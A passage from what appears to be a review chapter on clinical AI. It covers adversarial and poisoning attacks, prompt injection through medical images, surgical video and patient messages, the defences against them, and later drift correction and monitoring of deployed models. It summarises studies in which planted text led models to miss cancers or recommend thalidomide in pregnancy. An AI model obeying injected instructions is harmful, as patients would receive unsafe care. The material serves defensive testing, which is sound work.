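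A certified decision can still be wrong, and the proof covers only the kind of change that the developer specified. A certificate for slight changes in brightness doesn't apply to a rotated image, a swapped side marker or another patient's scan. In free text, even defining a small change is hard, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data doesn't need access to the hospital. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often build on language models that others have trained on public text. False information planted in that text could therefore reach many products.

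Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated a data-poisoning attack in a *Nature Medicine* study. They inserted false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Eric Oermann, whose team ran the study, told NYU Langone that language models rely heavily on unverified data.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. In a dataset of 100 billion words, 0.001% is a million words, or about ten novels. Scores on standard language tests didn't change, so a hospital couldn't have found the fault by comparing them. The increase in harmful answers is modest, however, and it was measured on prompts chosen to provoke them, so it isn't an estimate of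 harm in ordinary use.

An attacker who can edit a trained model can corrupt it without altering its training data. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reported that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to plant false biomedical facts. The researchers tested 1,025 such facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

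Deliberate manipulation can damage a model's answers on only one topic, so testers need questions about the topics an attacker would choose, such as a particular drug or vaccine. Clinicians should check the answers, since a second model trained on the same text could repeat the falsehood.

### Instructions hidden in images and records

A prompt injection can place instructions in a written record or in text inside an image. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy pictures, tissue slides and photographs of melanomas. They ran 594 attacks, all in simulation, that instructed the models to report that nothing was wrong.

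| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny lettering that a person could easily overlook worked about as well as large, clear lettering against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint lettering was much less effective against the two Claude models. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 18 patients, but the increases were large and occurred in all four models.

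Surgical video gives an attacker more places to insert text. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a sponge left in the patient. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | No attack | False text in one early frame | False text throughout the video | False text in the written request |
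|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 50% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 22% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 16% | 21% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 24% | 21% |

When false text throughout the clip said there was no bleeding, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on clips with bleeding fell from 100% to 77%. When the text said there was bleeding, the model's accuracy on clips without any fell from 90% to 67%. Each figure is based on ten clips.

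Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. These descriptions became less accurate under attack, and the researchers conclude that the injected text disrupts perception, not just the final answer. The descriptions are limited evidence for this, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict. Asking for the reasoning was not a dependable defence. Under attack, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

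Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations with three small commercial models and included a prompt injection in half of the conversations. The models recommended an unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection and in 4 of the 108 without one. Two turns later, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the attacked conversations.

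The researchers then tested whether larger models would recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%, and the test covered only one scenario. In this test, malicious code in the browser rewrote the patient's message. An attacker with that much control could also display false advice without deceiving any model.

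Planting a document takes less access than data poisoning because the attacker only has to write something that the model will later read, such as a web page or a referral letter. In August 2026, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* described this risk as often more pressing than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

### Defences and their costs

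Adversarial training exposes a model to the worst changes during development. The developer chooses the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training patients, of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), for every change δ up to size ε

where L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Each training step therefore includes a search for the most damaging δ. If the search takes ten steps, each about as expensive as an ordinary training step, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation.

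The model may also lose accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a disease brightens each pixel by only 0.005. An attacker who can change pixels by the same amount can erase or fake that sign, so a model that withstands such attacks can't rely on it. The FDA draft recommends that manufacturers explain how they manage this trade-off. The protection also covers only the kinds and sizes of change used in training.

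Input checks reject data that don't fit the expected pattern, such as impossible values and damaged files. They would miss the attack in the linear example because every altered pixel still has a normal brightness. Some developers therefore train a second model to recognise attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) found that medical networks can be more vulnerable to attack than networks for everyday photographs, but simple detectors recognised the attacks with an AUC above 0.98.

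Such a detector could still be of little use because attacks are rare. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread for genuine and altered images, an AUC of 0.98 means it can catch 93% of altered images while wrongly flagging 7% of genuine ones. If one image in 10,000 is altered, 100,000 images will produce about nine correct warnings and about 7,300 false ones. An attacker who knows about the detector can also search for a change that evades it and still causes the model to make an error.

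Filters for injected text have a similar drawback. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of defences for systems in which several language models confer, tests two such filters, and a record flagged by either one gets no answer. Genuine notes also contain instructions, such as "disregard the previous dose", and a filter that blocks such a note leaves the clinician without help. A saboteur might also plant suspicious text to get records blocked.

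Clusmann and colleagues tried to prevent attacks by telling the models to behave ethically, by adding a second copy of the model as a supervisor, and by doing both. All of these defenses failed for three of the four models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Provenance controls record where data came from and whether anyone has changed them. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and altering a single pixel changes it. If the scanner's software stores the hash, the hospital can detect later tampering, but not fraud by a clinic that alters the image before the hash is stored. Routine compression also changes the hash, so staff have to record a new one after every legitimate change. A hash of the model's weights can detect tampering after release, but not poisoning that happened earlier.

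Developers can't check the origin of billions of web pages by hand. Alber and colleagues instead compared a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. The method caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but roughly one in five of its warnings was wrong.

Access limits restrict who can query a model, how often, and what it returns. Showing only "flagged" or "not flagged" makes it harder for an attacker to find the decision boundary, but it also hides the risk score from clinicians and from auditors, who need it to check calibration. These limits do little against an insider or someone who practises attacks on a similar model.

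For agents, the important limit is on what the software may do. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) argues for safety controls in the surrounding workflow rather than relying on models to detect injected data. For example, a hospital can let an agent draft a prescription but require a clinician to sign it. This review takes staff time, and a clinician who approves hundreds of correct drafts may stop reading them closely.

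### Are such attacks realistic in hospitals?

The attacks in the studies described here were experiments, and none of the studies documents a manipulated clinical model in a working hospital. *The Model Knows Better* does not examine how injected text would get into a record.

Sceptics can also point out that most wrongdoers have easier methods. A clinic that wants to bill for a needless operation can submit another patient's scan or write a false report, without calculating thousands of tiny pixel changes. A criminal who has broken into a hospital's network can encrypt its records and demand a ransom.

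These points justify giving pixel-level attacks a low priority in many hospitals, but they apply less to prompt injection, which requires no mathematics and sometimes doesn't require breaking into hospital systems. Clusmann and colleagues note that hospitals routinely receive scans from outside providers, some on unprotected discs. Attackers also break into hospital systems. Zhang and colleagues report that ransomware and similar attacks on health care escalated between 2010 and 2024 and now compromise millions of patient records a year.

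The lack of a documented case of manipulation is only weak evidence of safety. A missed tumour looks the same whether the model erred on its own or someone altered the scan, and a hospital that keeps neither the original file nor its hash can't tell afterwards which happened.

### Choosing a proportionate scope

The tester starts by listing every input and asking who can change it before it reaches the model, what that person would gain, and whether an easier fraud would achieve the same thing. The answers determine which tests are worth running.

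| System | Who can change the inputs | Proportionate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score with nine values typed in by staff | Staff at the clinic | Fuzz and penetration tests; an audit of entries near the threshold |
| Image model connected to the hospital's own scanner | Insiders, or intruders in the network | The same security tests; a check that the software rejects files with a wrong hash |
| Image model that approves payments to outside clinics | People who profit from the decision | Robust accuracy under several strong attacks; checks for reused scans |
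| Language model that reads outside documents | Anyone who can write such a document | Injection through every type of document the model reads |
| Any model retrained on incoming data | Anyone who supplies those data | Records of origin; a fixed set of trusted cases after each retraining |

Auditing typed entries requires only a count of scores near the treatment threshold. Suppose a hospital expects about 40 patients a year to score just below a 10% threshold and about 40 just above it. If it finds 15 below and 65 above, staff may be adjusting values to qualify patients for treatment. The cause could also be innocent, such as a habit of rounding measurements up, so someone should compare the entries with the original laboratory results.

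In an injection test, the tester runs each case with and without the planted text, as Lee and colleagues did, because a model sometimes gives unsafe advice even without an attack. Results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. *The Model Knows Better* counts an attack only if it changes a correct answer to the one the attacker wanted, so it leaves out changes to any other wrong answer. *MPIB* (2026), a set of medical injection tests, warns that success rates can treat obeying a harmless formatting instruction the same as making a dangerous recommendation. A hospital should therefore count changed decisions and grade the harm each one could do.

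Because an attacker can keep trying, the tester should report the share of cases in which at least one attack worked, along with the attacks' average success rate.

Hospitals need to test for prompt injection themselves. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the language models most exposed to prompt injection currently reach hospitals without FDA review of their defences. The three injection studies also tested models from 2025 or earlier, so a hospital needs to test the version it uses and should repeat the tests whenever staff connect the model to a new source of documents.

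## Correcting a failing model and monitoring it in use

When a test or a run of bad alerts shows that a model is failing, the hospital can correct its scores, change the threshold, have the model retrained or stop using it. The right choice depends on what has changed, because a remedy that works for one kind of shift can do harm under another.

### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

If only the prevalence has changed, one formula corrects every score. Following Bayes' rule, the hospital multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. With p for the original score, π for the prevalence in the development data and π′ for the prevalence now,

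new odds = p/(1 − p) · [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Suppose a model from a hospital where the prevalence is 10% predicts a risk of 30% for a patient at a clinic where the prevalence is 2%. Her predicted odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. The clinic's prevalence odds divided by the hospital's are 0.0204/0.111, or 0.184. Multiplying the two results gives corrected odds of 0.079, which is a risk of 7.3%. At an operating threshold of 10%, she no longer triggers an alert.

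The formula assumes that the scores were calibrated at the old prevalence and that P(x|y) has not changed. P(x|y) stays almost exactly the same when developers change the prevalence themselves by leaving out healthy patients at random. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this when building models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. They trained on five patients without the condition for every patient with it, a prevalence of 17%, although only 1.5% of patients at one hospital had sepsis. The models overestimated risk until the researchers corrected them. For sepsis at that hospital, the formula would turn a score of 50% into a risk of about 7%.

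A hospital can estimate its prevalence before the diagnoses arrive if it knows the model's sensitivity and specificity. The share of patients who trigger an alert, q, consists of true and false alerts, and solving for the prevalence gives

π′ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and 114 alerts per 1,000 patients, the estimated prevalence is (0.114 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 2%. When the disease is rare, a small error in the specificity changes this estimate a lot. If the specificity were 89%, the same alert rate would give a prevalence of 0.6%, so it is safer to count diagnoses once they are available.

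Under concept shift, the correction can do harm. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a 30% risk of dying and 800 have a 5% risk, so 100 die. A new drug lowers the risk in the high-risk group to 5% but does not change it for the others, so 50 die. A hospital that sees mortality fall from 10% to 5% might apply the correction.

| | Original score | Corrected score | True risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 patients who used to be at high risk | 30% | 17% | 5% |
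| 800 other patients | 5% | 2.4% | 5% |

The corrected scores are still more than three times too high for the first group, and they are now too low for the second, whose scores were right before. These errors nearly cancel out, so the corrected model predicts 53 deaths, close to the actual 50, and someone checking only the total would find little wrong. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a realistic example. A model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccination began would dangerously overestimate the risk afterwards, and a single correction factor would suit neither vaccinated nor unvaccinated patients.

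### Recalibration and new thresholds

Recalibration uses recent local patients with known outcomes to adjust the scores. A common form is

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b · ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the original score and p′ the new one. The prevalence correction is the special case in which b is 1 and a is the logarithm of the odds ratio, here −1.69. If scores are too high or too low throughout, estimating a from the data may be enough. If high scores are too high and low scores too low, b must be below 1. With a at 0 and b at 0.5, for example, a score of 90% becomes 75% and a score of 10% becomes 25%. Platt scaling, the method that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used, estimates both numbers.

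As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it leaves the AUC unchanged and can't repair a shortcut. In the earlier X-ray marker example, patients with only the marker score higher than patients with only the true sign. At the second hospital, the patients with only the marker have the lower real risk, but recalibration would still rank them higher.

Moving the threshold is the natural response when the consequences of false alarms or missed cases have changed, such as when a treatment has become safer or the hospital has fewer beds. It can also correct decisions when every score has moved by the same amount, as with the new scanner that added 0.5. But clinicians who read the score itself would still see the wrong risk, so recalibration is usually better for a calibration fault.

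### Retraining and withdrawal

Retraining changes how the model combines its inputs, which can correct for a concept shift or remove a shortcut if the new data include the right patients. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues recommend recalibrating first when only the calibration has drifted, and retraining when the model's performance or clinical usefulness has deteriorated.

Adding training data can make a model worse at some hospitals. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death in hospital within two weeks. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by about 0.04 on average. But the more data from community hospitals the researchers used to adjust the model, the worse it did at academic ones. At one hospital, the model did best when they left another hospital's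 patients out of the training data.

A model retrained only on recent patients may lose what it had learned about rare conditions, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Guan and colleagues mention precautions such as mixing older cases into the new data or keeping parts of the model fixed. They also describe a study of 1.83 million discharge records in which models that predicted death in hospital remained effective for over a year, so frequent retraining isn't always necessary. A retrained model needs new tests, though the manufacturer may have agreed some updates with the FDA in advance in a predetermined change control plan.

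Withdrawing the model is the right choice when it could harm patients and nobody knows why it is failing, or when a repair would take longer than the hospital can safely wait. Staff then need to know how to work without the model, especially if it replaced an older checklist.

| What has changed | Remedy to try first | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | Prevalence correction | Any change in how sick or healthy patients look |
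| All scores too high or too low | Recalibration of a | A wrong order of patients |
| High scores too high, low scores too low | Recalibration of a and b | A wrong order of patients |
| Costs or capacity | New threshold | Scores that misstate the risk |
| Analyser or scanner | Conversion of readings, then recalibration | Detail that the new images no longer show |
| Treatment or definition of the disease | Retraining on patients since the change | Errors until enough new cases exist |
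| A shortcut no longer works | Retraining on data that break the link | A link that remains in the new data |
| Cause unknown, harm possible | Withdrawal | The loss of correct alerts |

### Training methods meant to survive a shift

Developers can try to prevent these failures by training on data from several hospitals and favouring decisions that work at all of them. Ordinary training pools the patients and minimises the average penalty for wrong predictions, so large hospitals influence the model most.

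Group-based worst-case training minimises the loss at the hospital where it is highest. Suppose 900 training patients come from a large hospital and 100 from a small one. One model is wrong for 5% of patients at the large hospital and 25% at the small one, or 7% overall. A second is wrong for 9% and 12%, or 9.3% overall. Ordinary training would select the first model and worst-case training the second. The second model makes 23 more errors per 1,000 patients, and worst-case training does not directly protect patients at a hospital that resembles neither of these two.

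Invariant-feature methods look for inputs whose relation to the disease is the same at every training hospital. Trained on data from both hospitals in the marker example, such a method should drop the marker and keep the true sign. If the marker were linked to disease in the same way at both hospitals, the method would have no basis for dropping it. Zhu and colleagues also warn that suppressing differences between hospitals can remove real information about the disease when prevalence or patient mix changes.

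Anchor regression takes a milder approach. It starts from an "anchor", a variable such as the hospital that marks where the data differ, and penalises a model whose predictions are too high on average at one hospital and too low at another. If e stands for a hospital, n_e for its number of patients and r_e for the average of the actual minus the predicted values there, the method minimises

Σ_e [ Σ_i (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (γ − 1) · n_e · r_e² ]

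Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression. At a hospital with 100 patients and an average error of 0.5, the extra penalty is 25 when γ is 2 and 100 when γ is 5. In theory, a linear model trained this way is protected against shifts that resemble the differences between the training hospitals but are larger. The theory doesn't cover kinds of shift that don't occur among those hospitals.

### Does robust training beat ordinary training?

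Many researchers doubt that these methods work better than well-tuned ordinary training on pooled data. The doubt goes back to DomainBed, a set of tests that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020, in which specialised methods often failed to beat simple baselines. Later clinical comparisons also had mixed or negative results.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. It applied the method to 400,000 intensive care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China, predicting circulatory failure, kidney injury, and blood levels of lactate and creatinine. Most of the experiments used the three most unusual databases, including one from a Chinese children's hospital, only for testing. Anchor methods improved predictions for databases outside the training data,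 and the researchers call the gains notable, particularly for the databases that differed most.

*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization (2025)* reports large gains in predicting readmissions at hospitals outside the training data. The AUC was 0.513 with ordinary training, 0.583 with an invariant-feature method and 0.621 with the paper's own method. A reference model labelled "oracle" reached 0.693. These results contradict the claim that robust training never helps, but the ordinary model was barely better than chance and therefore easy to improve on. DomainBed had already shown that such comparisons depend heavily on whether the ordinary model is properly tuned.

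Zhu and colleagues reported smaller gains, of about 0.035 in AUC, for predicting deaths in intensive care. The evidence now supports a narrower version of the doubters' claim. Robust training can help, particularly at unusual hospitals, but the largest of these AUC gains was over a weak ordinary model.

Some methods improve calibration and leave the ranking of patients almost unchanged. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied patients at six hospitals after surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. It gave more weight to training patients from risk groups that were more common in a published meta-analysis than in the training data. If a risk group made up 20% of the meta-analysis population but 10% of the training data, each of its patients would count twice. The weighting improved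 calibration in most settings.

In the same study, a model was better calibrated when the hospital that supplied its development data had a recurrence rate close to the new hospital's. A hospital choosing between published models could use this as a first filter. The comparisons repeatedly pair the same six hospitals, so they provide less independent evidence than the small p-values suggest.

Local data may help more than a clever training method. According to Londschien and colleagues, a hospital with very few patients of its own should use the external model unchanged, one with more should refit that model on its patients, and one with plenty should train only on its own data because the external data add nothing more. They cite earlier work in which quadrupling the external data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

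### Letting the model abstain

A model can also leave uncertain cases to a clinician. The simplest rule is to abstain when the score is near the threshold. If the density of scores there is 4, as in the earlier example, abstaining within 2.5 percentage points on either side sends 20% of patients to a clinician. The rule does not refer a patient whose inputs are unlike the training data if the score is wrong but far from the threshold.

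Conformal prediction sets the rule for when a model abstains so that errors stay below a chosen rate. Suppose a developer wants at most 10% errors and has 99 past patients with known diagnoses. For each patient, she calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. The 90th smallest value is the cut-off. For a new patient, the software calculates 1 minus the probability of each possible diagnosis, lists the diagnoses with values at or below the cut-off, and abstains unless the list contains exactly one.

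The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, because her value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The list misses her true diagnosis only if her value is among the top ten, which happens at most 10% of the time. The guarantee applies to any model, although a poor one will abstain often.

When the population shifts, the new patient's value is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank, so the argument fails. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate across all patients. Suppose the list omits the correct answer for 5% of healthy patients and 55% of sick ones. The overall error rate is 10% when prevalence is 10%, but 30% in a clinic where half the patients are sick. Setting a separate cut-off for each diagnosis protects against a shift in prevalence alone, but not against a change of scanner.

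### Conformal guarantees in medical summaries

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used this approach to check summaries that a language model had written from doctor–patient conversations, hospital records, X-ray reports and scientific articles. A second language model scored how well the source supported each sentence, and the software flagged poorly supported ones. The aim was that no more than 15% of documents would contain an invented statement without a flag. With n calibration documents, of which a share R contain such a statement, the rule is to flag as few sentences as possible while

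R · n/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 350 documents, at most 51 may fail. On new documents from the same five collections, the average failure rate was between 5.7% and 12.8%.

Abstaining from whole summaries achieved the same kind of guarantee but rejected 28% to 84% of them, depending on the collection and the rule. Flagging individual sentences marked 8% to 24% of each summary and let the clinician keep the draft. A separate check for omissions was much less selective. For long documents, the reader had to review 62% to 72% of the source sentences, which saves little time.

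The researchers then deliberately broke the assumption by setting the cut-off on short discharge records from one health system and applying it to long ones. The failure rate was 17.5%, above the 15% limit, compared with 12.7% when they mixed the lengths at random. Longer summaries have more chances to fail. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing an unflagged invention, a 10-sentence summary fails about 10% of the time and a 20-sentence summary about 18%. In the other four collections, the rate stayed below the limit.

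For omissions, the target was to leave at most 15% of a document's missing facts unmarked, on average. Thresholds set on one collection met this target on another in 19 of 20 combinations, and the exception was 15.5%. The guarantee no longer applied on the new collections, but the thresholds usually met the target because the rates on the original collections were only 2% to 10%, which left room for them to rise. A hospital can build in such a margin deliberately, but it has to test whether the margin is wide enough.

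GPT-5 labelled the calibration data, so the guarantee is also limited to errors as GPT-5 defines them. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the conversations, the share of omissions left unmarked was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21% by the other's. These figures are imprecise because the sample is small, but a conformal guarantee doesn't resolve disagreement about what counts as an error.

### Monitoring in order

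*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* recommends combining preventive, preemptive, responsive and reactive maintenance because each has its own limitations. For a hospital, the quickest checks should come first:

1. Check the inputs before every score. The software rejects impossible values and wrong units, and staff track how often each input is missing and what its average is.
2. Watch the scores. Staff compare the average score and the share of patients above the threshold with a reference period, separately for each department.
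3. Add outcomes when they arrive, and calculate calibration, sensitivity and positive predictive value. A two-week death risk takes at least two weeks to check, and a ten-year risk of heart disease takes ten years.
4. Set alarm limits in advance for each measure, with a response to each alarm.
5. Name a person who can switch the model off without asking a committee, and a deputy for nights and holidays.

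Monitoring only a model's performance can miss a shift in the data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that performance is a poor proxy for drift, and that the number of patients determines which drifts a test can detect.

Language models need one more check if the supplier can change them remotely. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 chose a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. Some of those changes were probably random, so a hospital should run a fixed set of cases several times on the first day and compare later runs with that baseline.

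### Detecting shifts without outcomes

Subasri and colleagues built a detector that needs no outcomes after the model goes into use. They first turned each patient's many inputs into a single score, using the prediction model itself. This step is called a black-box shift estimator, because it uses only the model's output. They then compared old and new scores with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

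MMD² = average similarity within the old scores + average similarity within the new scores − 2 · average similarity between old and new

Suppose two scores have a similarity of 1 if they are on the same side of the threshold and 0 otherwise. If 10% of old scores and 20% of new scores are above the threshold, the average similarity is 0.82 between two old scores, 0.68 between two new scores, and 0.74 between an old score and a new one. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, or 0.02. It would be zero if the same share of old and new scores were above the threshold. In practice, MMD² uses a graded similarity, so it also detects other changes in the scores. A statistical test then shows whether the result is larger than chance would explain.

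| Change in Toronto | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Younger patients | Yes, and more clearly the younger they were |
| Sex | No |
| Arrival from a nursing home or another acute hospital | Yes |
| Model from community hospitals used at academic ones | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals used at community ones | No |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Different numbers of BNP and D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes |
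| COVID-19, whole period | No |
| COVID-19, 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The pandemic result shows why the length of the window matters, since a few abnormal weeks were not visible in the total. The troponin result could mean that the detector missed a change, or that the model hardly used troponin. If the model hardly used it, the detector was right not to raise an alert, but it would need to raise one for a model that relied on troponin.

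Some of the shifts hurt the model's performance. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. But a detector that uses only the model's scores can't tell a harmful shift from a harmless one, such as the arrival of sicker patients whom the model still scores correctly. It also can't detect a pure concept shift, where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs doesn't, because the scores of a fixed model then keep the same distribution too.

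The researchers also simulated updating the model whenever the detector found a shift, and this worked better than updating at fixed intervals. They report that updating raised the AUC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, which is implausibly large, so the study is better evidence for the detector than for the size of the gain from updating. Even if the updated model had been perfect, the unchanged one would have had an AUC of only 0.56, yet its AUCs for the patient groups they describe in detail were between 0.75 and 0.87.

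### A steady AUC with rising alerts

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues tracked how their models performed on later patients. At the community hospital, the AUC for sepsis barely changed and sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the alert rate rose every year.

| Year | Patients with sepsis | Patients with an alert | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.7% | 11.9% | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.5% | 13.1% | 0.964 |
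| 2020 | 1.2% | 14.7% | 0.955 |
| 2021 | 1.7% | 17.2% | 0.956 |

Even if the model had caught every case, false alerts would have risen from about 102 to 155 per 1,000 patients. Alerts for delirium and kidney injury also increased. The researchers think the likely cause is that patient records contained more observations each year. Records also grew at the other hospital, a specialised heart and diabetes centre, but alert rates stayed level, so each site needs its own monitoring.

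The study concludes that the models remained as useful as before, because their net benefit did not differ significantly between years. Net benefit counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones weighted by t/(1 − t), where t is the alert threshold. At the sepsis threshold of about 2.7%, one detected case offsets 36 false alerts. The 53 additional false alerts per 1,000 patients therefore lower net benefit as much as missing 1.5 of the 17 sepsis cases would. That loss is modest, though nurses who answer the alerts might weigh it differently.

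### Alarm limits and the off switch

An alarm limit must allow for chance. If a hospital scores 1,000 patients a week and normally flags 10%, the weekly share flagged varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Limits of two standard deviations would produce two or three false alarms a year. Tracking 20 such measures would produce almost one a week, and staff would soon ignore them. Limits of three standard deviations would cut this to about three a year across all 20. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health (2025)* argues that monitoring should use valid statistical tests of this kind.

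Wide limits fail to catch slow drift. The community hospital averaged about 280 stays a week, so a weekly limit set three standard deviations above the 2018 sepsis alert rate would be about 18%. In 2019, when the true rate was 13.1%, roughly one week in 80 would have exceeded that limit. The same limit calculated for the whole year would be 12.7%, which the 2019 rate would have clearly exceeded. A hospital should therefore check weekly totals for sudden faults and quarterly or yearly totals for gradual ones.

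During the COVID-19 pandemic, one hospital had to shut down its sepsis alert service after alerts more than doubled, according to earlier reports that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite. A hospital can make this decision more easily if it has agreed beforehand which warning signs justify a shutdown. For example, it might switch the model off immediately if the alert rate doubles, but review it within a week if the rate rises moderately. Whoever switches the model off should tell the wards at once, because clinicians may otherwise take the absence of alerts as a sign that patients are well.

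### How a useful model spoils its own data

Outcomes are the best evidence of whether a model is still accurate, but a successful model changes them by prompting treatment. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication and 900 patients a 5% risk. Clinicians treat the 100 higher-risk patients, which prevents half of the complications that group would have had.

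| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Clinicians treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Complications among the 900 others | 45 | 45 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 31% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The model is as good as before and has prevented complications in 20 patients, but every performance measure has worsened. A monitoring team could easily mistake this for drift.

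Retraining on these data would harm patients. The new model would estimate a 20% risk for patients like the 100, which is below the 25% threshold, so it would no longer flag them. Clinicians would stop treating them, and the 20 complications would return. The next retraining would raise their scores again. Subasri and colleagues list such feedback loops among the risks of continual updating.

The effect can also hide a failure. If the untreated risk of the flagged patients rose to 80% and treatment still halved it, 40% would have complications, as the model predicted. The model would look perfectly calibrated even though it underestimated their untreated risk by half. Alerts can distort the data in the opposite direction by prompting more tests, as may have happened with the Epic sepsis model.

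### Getting outcomes that can be trusted

Hospitals have several ways to estimate what would have happened without the alerts:

| Approach | What the hospital needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hide alerts for a random share of patients | Ethical approval and enough patients | Some patients lose the benefit of an alert |
| Compare with wards or hospitals that don't have the model yet | A staggered introduction | The sites may differ in other ways |
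| Adjust for the treatment's effect | Records of who got treatment, and a reliable estimate of its effect | The answer depends on that estimate |
| Have clinicians review flagged cases | Staff time and a written standard | Reviewers may be influenced by the alert |
| Use an earlier sign of disease as the outcome | A sign that appears before treatment | It may predict the final outcome poorly |

Hiding alerts at random gives the clearest answer, because the two groups differ only by chance, and it also measures whether the alerts help. In the example, a hospital that hides alerts for one patient in ten needs 10,000 patients to observe 100 high-risk patients without an alert. The margin of error on their 40% risk is about ten percentage points. If the treatment works as assumed, hiding those 100 alerts allows about 20 complications that treatment would have prevented. That is hard to justify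 once a hospital knows the alerts work, but much easier when the model is new and their benefit is unknown.

Adjusting for treatment doesn't affect patients' care. If 20% of treated patients have complications and treatment halves the risk, their untreated risk is 40%. But if treatment prevents only a third of complications, their untreated risk is 30%, and a model that predicted 40% is overestimating. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients would make the treatment look less effective than it is. The hospital should repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible treatment effects, and raise an alarm only if the model looks wrong under both.

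A staggered introduction is often the best compromise. The hospital turns the alerts on in one ward after another, in random order if possible, while the software records scores without showing them in the wards still waiting. Nobody loses an alert they already had, and the waiting wards provide outcomes that the alerts haven't influenced. Once every ward has the model, this evidence stops, and the hospital has to rely on adjustment and case review, or hide a small share of alerts where the treatment makes little difference to patients.

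For retraining, the developer should keep records from before the model was introduced, and from wards still waiting for it, separate from those made after a ward starts using it. Records made without the model show patients' risk without alerts, though they become outdated as care changes. Records made after its introduction can be useful if they include whether each patient triggered an alert, whether the clinician saw it and what treatment followed. A hospital that doesn't store these details from the first day can't reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

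## What regulators ask for

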